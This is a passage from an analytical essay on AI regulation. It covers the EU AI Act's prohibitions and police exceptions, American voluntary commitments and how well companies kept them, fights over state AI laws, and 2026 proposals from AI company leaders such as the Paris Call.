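The list therefore grew between the proposal and the final law, which counts against the idea that the ethics phase had excluded such options. The prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

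The exceptions for police are wide. A country may let its police use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the law. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use, but in an emergency police can seek approval afterwards. The law does not cover military or national security uses.

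That exclusion removed one of the four red lines Metzinger had drafted for the EU's expert group, the one on autonomous weapons. The other three reached the law in some form, about five years after industry representatives had the words "red lines" taken out of a set of guidelines. Citizen scoring is now illegal, live facial recognition is partly banned, and AI systems that people might not recognize as AI must be disclosed.

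In the final negotiations, Parliament lost some of the bans it wanted, mostly because national governments opposed them. France and other member states wanted their police to keep live facial recognition, and they resisted a ban on emotion recognition at borders. Technology companies lobbied mainly over other parts of the law. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, a view that would have exempted them from the stricter duties if accepted. In November 2023, after lobbying by the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the large models behind chatbots. The final law includes binding rules for those models, though lighter ones than Parliament had asked for. This is consistent with Evers's finding that the open disagreements in the companies' documents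 were about moderate regulation. Companies may still have cared about the bans, since lobbyists can leave an argument to a government that is already making it.

In the supermarket case, the AI Act does some of what each side wants. The chain could not use software that judges applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, because the Commission's guidance extends the Act's ban on such software in the workplace to recruitment. The AI Now Institute had demanded something similar in 2019. Other interview software counts as high-risk, so the chain could use it if the supplier met requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements address the accent gap but don't give workers or applicants a veto.

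Even these conditions, which were due to apply from August 2026, have proved vulnerable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed keeping the existing prohibitions but postponing the conditions to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Ochigame argued that the industry supports moderate regulation and resists only the restrictive kind, but here companies spent their effort on delaying the moderate rules. Those rules would cost most of them money, while few firms sell prohibited products such as social scoring.

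### What American companies promised in 2023

The United States relied much more on promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting the models from theft, sharing information about risks and helping people recognize AI-generated images and sound, but none of the eight was a promise not to build something.

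*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on whether they had kept their commitments. The average was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

To get these figures, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had an outside group attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024, and two of them independently scored every item. The two agreed 76% of the time and discussed the rest with their colleagues to settle the scores.

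The scores count only what companies did publicly. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it got a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. This matters most for security against theft, because a careful company has some reason to keep its precautions private. The average score for that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies got a zero. Other scores were too generous. Several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound because their models didn't produce any. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

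Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, which is a serious defect if the public took them as a substitute for law. But the companies wrote that they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they weren't presenting them as a substitute.

A partial substitute came three months later, when Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. So the pledges did not delay the first binding federal rule by much, if at all, and the White House may have found it easier to impose duties that companies had already accepted. The rule lasted only until Trump returned to office in January 2025.

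Congress passed no general AI law in those years. The pledges could have reduced some of the pressure to pass one, but Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so its failure on AI hardly needs a special explanation. The evidence that the pledges mattered would be stronger if a politician had dropped a bill and cited them as the reason. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024, he instead said that a law aimed only at the largest models might create a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied openly against the bill, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

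A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Several of them had already been publishing such plans voluntarily, and their pledges became a model for the law. It left out the prohibition in the earlier bill.

### The attempt to stop the states

State laws on AI, such as California's, matter because Congress has done so little, and in 2025 some companies and politicians tried to block them. In March, OpenAI suggested to the White House that AI companies voluntarily partner with the federal government and get relief from state laws. Critics had warned about this kind of bargain, in which a company offers voluntary cooperation in exchange for fewer binding rules.

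In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The industry was divided. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the Senate's version because AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, and that he wanted a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

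A freeze on enforcing state AI laws would have narrowed the options far more than any set of ethics principles, because state legislatures have little reason to discuss laws their states can't enforce. Its supporters argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules and that America would lose to China, so they didn't need to persuade anybody that bans were unthinkable.

The argument was still going on in December 2026. In *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, Parekh (2026) described one possible outcome as a federal "floor, not a ceiling", meaning national minimum rules that states could exceed.

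### Company leaders ask for binding rules

On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow how fast they make AI more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. He and Amodei were asking for government involvement, but the government at first told them to handle the matter themselves. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on television the next day that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Politico summarized his position as placing that responsibility on technology companies rather than Congress.

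On September 29 Trump and the heads of several large companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories acknowledged in the text that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived, but three years later the companies signed another voluntary accord.

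This is the closest American match to Wagner's theory that politicians choose ethics as the easy option. But Johnson had rejected a moratorium more than two weeks before anyone signed the accord, so it can't have caused his opposition. At most, it made inaction easier to defend. Some of the companies had asked for more than they got.

AI company leaders asked for regulation again on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei would also let the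 government block the training or release of a model. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, a founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

A power to block training doesn't fit the claim that companies support only the two lower levels of regulation, because it would let the government forbid the companies' main product. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already moved in this direction when it called for the government to be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. But it also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and a power the government rarely used would leave the companies' business much as it is. How restrictive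 the proposal is depends on who would decide and what would count as too dangerous.

Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of what it will do without a law. It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but its voluntary waiting period is 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares for only a few weeks. Critics from political economy predicted this kind of pressure, and it gives Anthropic a sincere reason to want a law that binds its competitors too.

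David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to control. He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would crush the many businesses building small custom models. Ochigame had made nearly the same point in 2019, arguing that big firms can afford compliance staff, but concluded that the law should be stricter. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that it is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

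Amodei describes the plan as rules for the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. Sacks's charge is weaker against such rules than it would be against a law that made every business with a chatbot hire auditors. Companies also can't absorb a ban on training as a fixed cost. Still, a company that helps write the definition of a dangerous model could write one that covers its rivals' models before its own.

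The international agreement of that autumn required less. The Paris Call, signed on November 9, commits governments and companies to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to provide ways to shut down their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets no deadlines. It lists nine states and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are missing from both counts. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk, and a French safety group complained that the document was too weak.

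The Paris Call is thin in the sociologists' sense. It describes the adoption of AI as an "unprecedented" driver of progress and aims to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which leaves only the question of how to make adoption safe. The same could have been said of most company principles seven years earlier.

Neither Amodei's five principles nor the Paris Call would put AI systems under public ownership, give workers a say over the software that employers use on them, or tax the companies to pay for the jobs they eliminate. They also don't ban any particular use, such as live facial recognition or the scoring of job applicants, so the supermarket chain could carry on as before.

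Company leaders have also left out stopping altogether, but they did so after arguing about it in public with people who favor it. Amodei calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares his plan to easing off the accelerator slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. It says the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models, according to VandeHei and Allen.

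Whether any of these proposals becomes law will depend more on Congress and the president than on the companies' vocabulary. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and some of the new members want strict rules. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.
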